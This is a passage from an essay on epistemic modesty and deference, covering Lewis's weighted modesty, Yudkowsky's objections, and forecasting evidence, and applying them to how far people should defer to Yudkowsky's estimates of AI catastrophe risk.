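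Lewis recommends that Adam and Beatrice meet in the middle, at 0.6, even if they have only told each other their numbers. This is a mistake if their evidence is separate. Starting from 0.5, Adam's odds of 4 to 1 and Beatrice's of 2 to 3 multiply to 8 to 3, or about 0.73. Lewis concedes in a footnote that plain averaging doesn't quite work, and expects a better formula to give much the same results. The difference between 0.6 and 0.73 is substantial, but his main claim still holds, because Adam and Beatrice end up at the same number and neither has given their own opinion extra weight.

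*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that multiplying experts' odds may help a layperson when experts disagree. If two experts both started at 0.5 and are now at 0.9 and 0.3 based on separate evidence, the combined probability is about 0.79, because the first expert must have seen stronger evidence. This partly answers Robin Hanson's doubt that readers can pick sides, but it assumes that both experts are honest and that neither is overconfident.

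### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky accepts much of the mathematics behind the case for deference. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same prior probabilities cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Tyler Cowen and Hanson later extended the result to weaker conditions. If two people with the same priors keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake.

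One of Finney's examples, which Lewis quotes, illustrates how such reasoners come to agree. Somebody tosses two coins out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, another person learns that the second is heads, and each of you reports a probability of 1/2 that both are. Either of you would have reported 0 after learning of a tail, so you can each infer that the other learned of a head and raise your probability to 1. Averaging your reports would have left you both at 1/2. Yudkowsky complains that modest people try to reach agreement without doing the reasoning that produces it. Aumann's conditions also seldom hold between real people, who start from different assumptions and can't be sure that the other person is thinking clearly.

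He thinks they did roughly hold between himself and his colleague Anna Salamon, who later led the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops. They were designing a lesson on ignoring sunk costs, the money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local discussion groups. Salamon listened to his reasons and still thought they should improvise a session and see what happened. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. He concluded that she could be right even when his usual ways of judging who was thinking more clearly favored him. Since then he has tried to avoid lasting disagreements with her.

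Yudkowsky doubts that modesty would have helped, because an outsider comparing their records at the time would have backed him. A commenter replied that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher instead of choosing between two amateurs. That is a fair answer. Lewis could also endorse Yudkowsky's response to the failure, which was to give a particular person's opinion more weight after seeing evidence of her judgment.

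Yudkowsky rejects deferring without evidence of that kind. Probability theory requires you to take account of everything you know, including how you think. If you have studied Bayes's rule, practiced estimating probabilities and checked your results, you should estimate your accuracy from how well people do after such training. Modesty, as he sees it, means considering only that you are one of the many people who trust their own methods, a group that includes every crackpot.

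He turns this into a formal principle, Rule M. Under this rule, you must assume that you are as fallible as the average person who believes their way of reasoning is better than average, whether that person bases it on the Bible, the words of Mohammed or Bayes's rule. You may not judge your fallibility by only the people who share your method.

The rule has absurd consequences. Dreamers usually think they are awake, so if a third of the moments in which people believe this are dreams, then under the rule you should think there is a 33% chance that you are asleep now. Many psychiatric patients have believed that they were far more intelligent than any human, and all of them have been wrong. Under the rule, the first real superintelligent machine would therefore have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient.

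Yudkowsky's third example came from a conversation with a man who had suggested treating human brains as receivers handed out at random, so that nobody can presume theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky asked the man why he didn't believe in God, since most people's receivers indicate that God exists. "Just no," the man answered. Yudkowsky responded that anyone who may say this about God still has the discretion that modesty was supposed to take away.

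The dreaming example shows that Rule M is wrong. A steady, detailed view of the room is evidence that you are awake, even if dreamers fail to notice that they lack one. But the comparison is too favorable to people who trust their own reasoning, because everybody has woken from many dreams and can compare the two states, whereas people may never find out that they have poor judgment. Hanson makes a similar point in *Why Be Contrarian?* He grants that good reasoners may see real signs of their ability, but poor reasoners can neglect the signs that they lack it, and Yudkowsky does little to explain how you could tell which you are.

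### Does Rule M describe real modesty?

Rule M doesn't describe Lewis's version of modesty. Lewis weights people by reliability, so years of study or a record of good forecasts count in your favor, as long as you would count them equally for somebody else. A superintelligence could cite its test results. Rule M is closer to the view of Finney, who took the average opinion of humanity as his default, though he allowed exceptions and mentioned that he had no religious faith.

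Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He discounts the world's many believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because believers are probably more likely to enter the field. He lowers the figure because more intelligent and better-informed people tend to be atheists, but doesn't take it close to zero because some excellent thinkers are religious. He gives the resurrection of Jesus a probability of 0.005 and extrasensory perception one in a million.

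These numbers look sensible, but reaching them took a lot of judgment about whose opinions to discount, and Lewis admits that such choices leave room to fudge the answer. Yudkowsky's question about God is therefore still a partial objection. Lewis accepts that deference has to start from some reasoning of your own. He compares deferring to using scientific instruments, which people could learn to trust only by first relying on their senses.

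Choosing which experts to defer to can be even harder. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said it could. Lewis suggests finding out whether either group persuaded the other, or what informed third parties did. The American and German governments, for example, both acted on the physicists' view. These checks may be quicker than learning the physics, though he concedes that the more carefully you compare groups of experts, the closer you come to judging the question yourself.

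Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Finney thought he could safely make an exception for modesty because overconfidence would hardly lead anyone to a doctrine of self-distrust. This defense is weak because people can be overconfident about any theory, including one that recommends humility. Lewis suggests that the philosophers may be asking what a person is entitled to believe, rather than which policy makes beliefs more accurate, and notes that many other theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. He exempts modesty from its own rule, an exemption he calls inelegant. A policy can improve your accuracy even if it can't justify itself, but someone who makes this exception can't insist that nobody else ever make one.

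### Keeping two credences

If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence, and a mistaken consensus would never change. To avoid this, Lewis suggests keeping two numbers for each question. Your "credence by my lights" is what you would believe from the arguments alone. Your "credence all things considered" also accounts for what other people think, and it is the one to bet on. A researcher can then spend years on a theory she finds convincing while accepting that it is probably wrong. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) had already discussed the lack of a good name for the first kind of belief, which is arguably more useful for other people to hear.

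Mixing up the two distorts the consensus. Suppose Beatrice hears that Adam's credence is 0.8, moves her own from 0.4 to 0.6, and announces only the new figure. Charlie, whose own credence is 0.4, then averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6, while the three original opinions average 0.53. Adam's view has a weight of one half in Charlie's average instead of one third. In a larger group, such errors can build up into a consensus that the evidence doesn't support. Lewis therefore thinks people should usually publish the credence they had before deferring to others and use the updated one for their own decisions.

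This solves the problem in principle, but few people may be willing to devote a career to an idea they expect to fail. Lewis allows that groundbreaking researchers may generally need to be overconfident. Hanson thinks that anyone trying hard for a major advance can reasonably assume they are better than others, at least on topics close to their own work.

### Who needs which advice?

Yudkowsky says his real reason for rejecting modesty is that he hasn't seen its advocates outperform other people. Scott Alexander replies in *Book Review* that this is the wrong test, because modesty is meant to prevent blunders, and avoiding a blunder doesn't make anyone famous. He gives the example of his father, saying modesty succeeded every time his father didn't buy a time-share.

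Yudkowsky also believes that his audience tends to be too cautious. He estimates that about 90% of the relevant advice he gives in person is to be less underconfident. One person he advised had planned to become a nurse, despite preferring physics, because nursing was certain to work out. He expects his readers to reason better than average, arguing that the world would look very different if the average person were like them.

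Alexander thinks this is probably true of the readers, but he compares the advice to a book that urges people to buy lots of stocks and is marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. The book may suit Buffett, but other readers can't learn from it that they aren't like him. Some of Alexander's friends agree that biased media mislead most people, but think they are exempt because their own news site backs everything up with statistics.

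Hanson adds that to pick the right side in a dispute between experts, you need to be better than those experts at judging whose reasoning to trust, not just more rational than the public. Yudkowsky points to his knowledge of Bayes's rule and of common biases, but offers no evidence that such knowledge gives people this ability. He has also argued that around 10% of undergraduates avoid any given bias in laboratory tests, and that with practice he should be able to match them. Even if he can, that doesn't show that he has better judgment than specialists.

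Yudkowsky suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because they fear failing in public, and partly because they resent others who attempt more than their social standing seems to allow. Alexander doubts the second explanation. If you say that John's proof of a famous mathematical conjecture is probably wrong because he has never taken a math class, you are using a rule that usually works, whatever you feel about his status. Yudkowsky himself warns that an idea isn't false just because people have suspect motives for believing it.

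### Evidence from forecasting

A commenter on chapter 6 suggested that Yudkowsky test his approach in the forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence. The commenter thought that Philip Tetlock's research on these tournaments favored modesty, because carefully combined forecasts beat almost every individual. Another commenter objected that some people, known as superforecasters, beat the average participant year after year.

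The two also disagreed about extremizing, which means pushing a combined forecast further from 50%. This improves the combined forecasts of ordinary participants, as you would expect if they have separate evidence. If each says 70% for a different reason, all their reasons together should justify a forecast above 70%. But extremizing makes the combined forecasts of superforecasters worse. The first commenter thought this was because superforecasters have already learned from one another, as modest people should. The second replied that they might simply be ignoring weaker forecasters, which would also fit the result.

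The tournaments do count against treating everyone's judgment as equal. Tetlock told the first commenter that ordinary participants' forecasts were 10 to 30 times less useful than superforecasters'. But the success of combined forecasts suggests that even very good forecasters should usually adopt the combined view of others as good as themselves. Lewis's weighted modesty fits both findings. Tetlock also found that commitment to updating beliefs and self-improvement predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did, which gives Yudkowsky some support. People who work at their judgment may well improve it, and they can use their tournament scores to check whether they have improved.

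Most disputes with experts offer no such scores, and without them people tend to favor their own judgment. *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) reports two experiments with about 200 Americans in each. Participants estimated the number of animals in a picture or predicted state results in the 2020 presidential election, then saw one other participant's answer and could revise their own. They received no feedback until the end. When nothing marks either person as more reliable, the best policy is to give both answers equal weight, which here meant moving halfway. On average, participants moved 37% of the way in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Even when they were unsure and the other person was confident, they moved only 50% and 37%. The participants weren't chosen for their skill at reasoning, so Yudkowsky's readers could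 still be an exception, but a reader who feels like one would first need to rule out this common bias.

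## How far should people trust their own judgment about AI?

In his opening chapter, Yudkowsky also uses his own field as an example. He writes that before 2015, plenty of people were working to make AI more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of designing AI systems whose goals stay safe as the systems become more powerful. He asks whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do on alignment, since otherwise academics would presumably have been doing it.

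The chapter leaves that question open, but the theory in the rest of the book suggests an answer. Alignment before 2015 resembled the neglected project in Yudkowsky's toy model of academia. Almost nobody worked on alignment, so a paper had few readers who might cite it, and a funder gained little prestige by supporting the work. Useful work could go undone for years under those conditions.

AI companies have different incentives with a similar result. A company that builds a more capable system collects the revenue, but if the system causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people. Yudkowsky calls this problem "decisionmakers who are not beneficiaries". Customers can't easily tell a safe system from one that only behaves well in demonstrations, so extra safety earns the company little. A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals, even if they would all prefer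 to move more slowly. Some alignment work is profitable because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. Companies have the least incentive to prevent failures that would appear only in much more powerful systems.

This explains why people might neglect a real problem, but people also neglect problems that don't exist. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that useful alignment work was possible before 2015, and are 95% sure that academics would have ignored the subject if no useful work was possible.

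- If academics were as quick to take good problems as traders are to correct share prices, there might be a 5% chance that they would miss useful work. Seeing them ignore alignment should lower your probability from 50% to 5%.
- If their incentives were poor, the chance that they would miss it might be 80%. Seeing them ignore alignment should then lower your probability only to about 46%.

The numbers are invented, but the probability falls in both cases. Bad incentives make academic silence a weak argument against working on alignment, but they don't turn it into an argument in favor.

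In a discussion under Yudkowsky's chapter, one commenter described a roommate who wanted to buy the new iPhone on its first day and resell it in Argentina. The roommate thought others weren't doing this because few people both spoke Spanish well enough to deal on the black market and were willing to queue at 3 a.m. A commenter from Argentina, who had looked into the idea for other electronics, replied that import duties, taxes and the time involved probably wiped out the profit. This commenter warned that having a plausible story about why everyone else has missed an opportunity is far from knowing that the opportunity exists.

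Another commenter, a derivatives trader for over 20 years, once made a lot of money from options that much larger banks seemed to be underpricing. In the trader's experience, such mistakes last longest when a product is new, demand is growing fast or the market around it is changing. AI fits that description, so it may be a better field than most for people who disagree with the experts. But the trader could tell who was right from the profits, while someone predicting a catastrophe gets no such feedback until it is too late to act on it.

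Other people's opinions also deserve more weight now than they did before 2015. Back then, Yudkowsky mostly disagreed with people who had never considered the problem. Since then, many researchers have studied his arguments and concluded that he is too pessimistic. Bad incentives might explain their disagreement too, but that explanation would need its own evidence.

### Should people defer to Yudkowsky?

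In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, worried that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, were adopting this view out of respect for him. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He cited several earlier predictions:

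- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that improved itself and quickly transformed the world, without much computing power. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest.

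Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says a full record would look better. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

Judging a new prediction of doom by an old one is a loose use of the outside view. The research supporting the outside view relied on many closely similar cases, such as how late people had finished their shopping in earlier years. People arguing about AI also use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Some of these are good methods, but that research doesn't support them. Yudkowsky suggests asking whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another, because if it does, you are only drawing an analogy.

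By that test, the nanotechnology example is an analogy. It is still some evidence about Yudkowsky, though little about AI. Garfinkel doesn't accept Yudkowsky's youth as an excuse, since very few people that age predict human extinction within about a decade and spend years working to prevent it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for original work. Many cautious people have no comparable failures because they never made large claims. Judging people by their records also rewards those who publish the views they hold after deferring to others, a habit that Gregory Lewis warned can distort a consensus. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but after correcting for that, he would still give Yudkowsky's general outlook considerable weight, mainly as a guide to which ideas deserve attention.

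Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that people making decisions also need accurate probabilities. For example, a funder might have to choose between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could end humanity. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a pandemic would matter in only about one case in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others. At Shah's own estimate, below 50%, it would matter in more than half.

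That gap almost disappears if the funder defers only partly. Suppose the funder would otherwise put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, and gives Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 30%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.0001, or about 67%, down from 95%. The value of preventing the pandemic falls by about 30% instead of by a factor of nearly 10,000. Ngo is right that moderate deference doesn't have to lead to extreme decisions, but Shah's example shows why a newcomer shouldn't simply adopt Yudkowsky's number.

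Garfinkel later conceded that his post hadn't done enough to show how Yudkowsky's failures should be weighed against his long experience and early insights. He still thinks the failures suggest a bias toward dramatic predictions. He adds that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true, because that person may be attached to the idea or may have got there early by being too confident. This seems a good answer to Ngo on probabilities, but it doesn't affect Ngo's point about finding ideas.

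*Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, goes further. The blogger, a former admirer, reports that Yudkowsky sounds persuasive on unfamiliar subjects but badly wrong on familiar ones. The main example concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Some philosophers think that if zombies are possible, consciousness can't be purely physical. Yudkowsky objected that consciousness must affect what we do. The philosopher David Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, replied that he had never committed himself to the view that consciousness has no effect on behavior.

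Yudkowsky seems to have misdescribed his opponents here. But a few philosophical disputes chosen by a critic can't show how often he is wrong, and they are a poor guide to his judgment of AI. The blogger admits to being out of his depth on AI and relies on Jacob Cannell, who has studied neuroscience and deep learning and thinks most of Yudkowsky's key assumptions are mistaken. Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree, for example, about whether the brain is close to the physical limit of energy efficiency for computing. Yudkowsky considers the idea absurd because brain cells must pump thousands of ions back into place after each signal. A reader who can't judge the physics must choose between two confident people, which is the difficulty Hanson raised about picking sides.

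*Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general case for restraint. Like Yudkowsky, the author starts from the stock market, where each bet against the consensus takes a lot of research. It argues that someone who finds a mistake in expert opinion must still correct more errors than they introduce, and that someone who rejects many consensuses at once won't have time to study each properly. The post recommends publishing in academic journals, where informed critics can respond.

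The best reply comes from Yudkowsky's theory, in which traders get paid for correcting a share price but academics may not get paid for correcting their field. A commenter who has published about ten papers related to AI reported that journals have little room for strange new ideas. That makes academic silence less informative, but outside criticism is still needed, and records of who was right are only useful if they are accurate. For example, the post's author accused Yudkowsky of quietly changing his mind about deep learning, the method behind modern AI, then withdrew the accusation after checking some old Facebook comments.

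### Forecasts with known results

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements about AI did produce a clear result. He made a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market page, quotes Christiano's estimates, which he made after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 on. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

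In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI said the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

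Yudkowsky's estimate made this result at least twice as likely as Christiano's did. If you had trusted their views of AI progress equally, you should now favor Yudkowsky's by about 2 to 1. If AI had failed, you should have favored Christiano's, but only by 92 to 84. Both forecasts did poorly under the squared penalty described earlier for Adam and Beatrice's oak tree. Christiano's penalty is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's, at 16%, is 0.71, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. You can't learn much about a forecaster from one question, but both men clearly underestimated AI here.

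Yudkowsky made the same kind of mistake in the bet on AI progress that he lost to John. In 2001 he was too optimistic about how soon AI would surpass humans, and later he underestimated its progress. So he hasn't always erred by predicting that AI would advance faster than it did.

General forecasting skill hasn't been a reliable substitute for knowledge of AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters about long-term dangers. A commenter under *Disciplined iconoclasm* points out that the AI experts did better at predicting fast progress, but suspects that effective altruists were more common among the tournament's experts than among its superforecasters. If so, the experts may have done better partly because many belonged to a community that already expected rapid progress, and the result doesn't show that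 specialists in general forecast better.

Even an excellent record of predicting AI progress would be little evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. Two people might both give AI a 90% chance of winning gold, even though one expects powerful AI to be safe and the other expects it to kill everyone. Because they gave the same forecast, AI winning the medal would give you no reason to prefer either person's view of the danger.

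An AI's result in a mathematics contest can still raise your estimate of the risk by making powerful AI seem closer. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of such AI this century and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came, for a total risk of 4%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 80%, the total doubles to 8%. To get anywhere near Yudkowsky's estimate, you would also have to raise the 10%. That figure depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals and whether people can detect and correct them, which a mathematics contest doesn't test.

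### Which experts count?

Lewis's rule of believing the relevant experts when they agree is hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about who the experts are. In the discussion of *Disciplined iconoclasm* in November 2025, the post's author said that most AI experts doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could be scaled up to match general human intelligence. The author complained that effective altruists ignored these experts. The commenter with AI publications replied that the movement did discuss such doubts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects powerful AI soon, had given a 30–40% chance that the current approach would stall. The commenter's list of people with relevant expertise included Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Hanson, all well known within the movement.

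Someone who builds AI systems may never have studied how they could cause a catastrophe. People who have studied this were often worried before they started, and Garfinkel warns that this may push their average estimate of the risk too high. Employees of AI companies see the newest systems first, but their interests could bias them in either direction. Reassuring the public protects sales, while warnings can advertise how powerful a product is or encourage regulation that hurts smaller competitors.

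These motives are a reason to want evidence beyond a company's word, but they don't make the danger less likely. *Extraordinary claims*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped create, gives the example of a stranger offering to rent you an apartment in New York. The stranger may be running a scam, which is a reason to check. But plenty of people own apartments in New York, so ordinary proof of ownership would be enough.

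Lewis's method for choosing between rival groups is to see whether one has persuaded the other. Yudkowsky persuaded many people that the danger from AI was serious, but not that disaster was nearly certain, so the method supports the first claim but not the second. Ngo says that effective altruists moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the decade before 2022. One convert was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had been publicly dismissive of AI risk and later wrote an analysis of why he had been. But Garfinkel reports that many researchers moved away from the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which was central to Yudkowsky's original case. The method is imperfect because people who found his arguments unconvincing may have left the discussion.

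### Concern and near-certainty

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks effective altruists accept some claims about AI too easily. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that something is possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations. One of his examples, which relies on Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, is Yudkowsky's claim about the Bank of Japan. He then asks what evidence supports forecasts of enormous growth from AI and very high estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

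Arbital replies that a claim is extraordinary, and so needs unusually strong evidence, if it contains many unsupported details or contradicts what we know about how the world works at a basic level. Extreme consequences or a shortage of believers don't make a claim extraordinary. For instance, before anyone had checked the temperature record, it would have been reasonable to expect carbon dioxide to warm the planet, because the gas was known to trap heat. The harm a warmer planet might cause had no bearing on whether the gas would trap heat.

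This is a good defense of being concerned about AI, since nothing we know about the world rules out a powerful machine that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It is a weaker defense of near-certainty that everyone will die, because a detailed story of how that happens has many steps, and any of them could be wrong. If disaster requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total probability is about 33%. For the total to reach 99%, each would need a probability of about 99.8%.

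Yudkowsky could answer that this is backwards, because if powerful AI can go wrong in many ways, survival requires a long list of successes. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people will be able to notice and fix mistakes as AI improves, or whether a single early failure would be fatal. Counting worried experts can't settle that, since worried experts can still disagree about how many chances people will get.

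In 2022, Garfinkel estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. He called even that "extremely high" and thought the danger might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. The Bentham's Bulldog post likewise calls AI "a genuine risk" and says Yudkowsky has probably done more good than harm by raising the alarm. A reader can share their concern while deferring to a wide range of people who have studied the problem. But believing that disaster is almost certain means siding with Yudkowsky against most of those people, and his reputation alone doesn't justify that.
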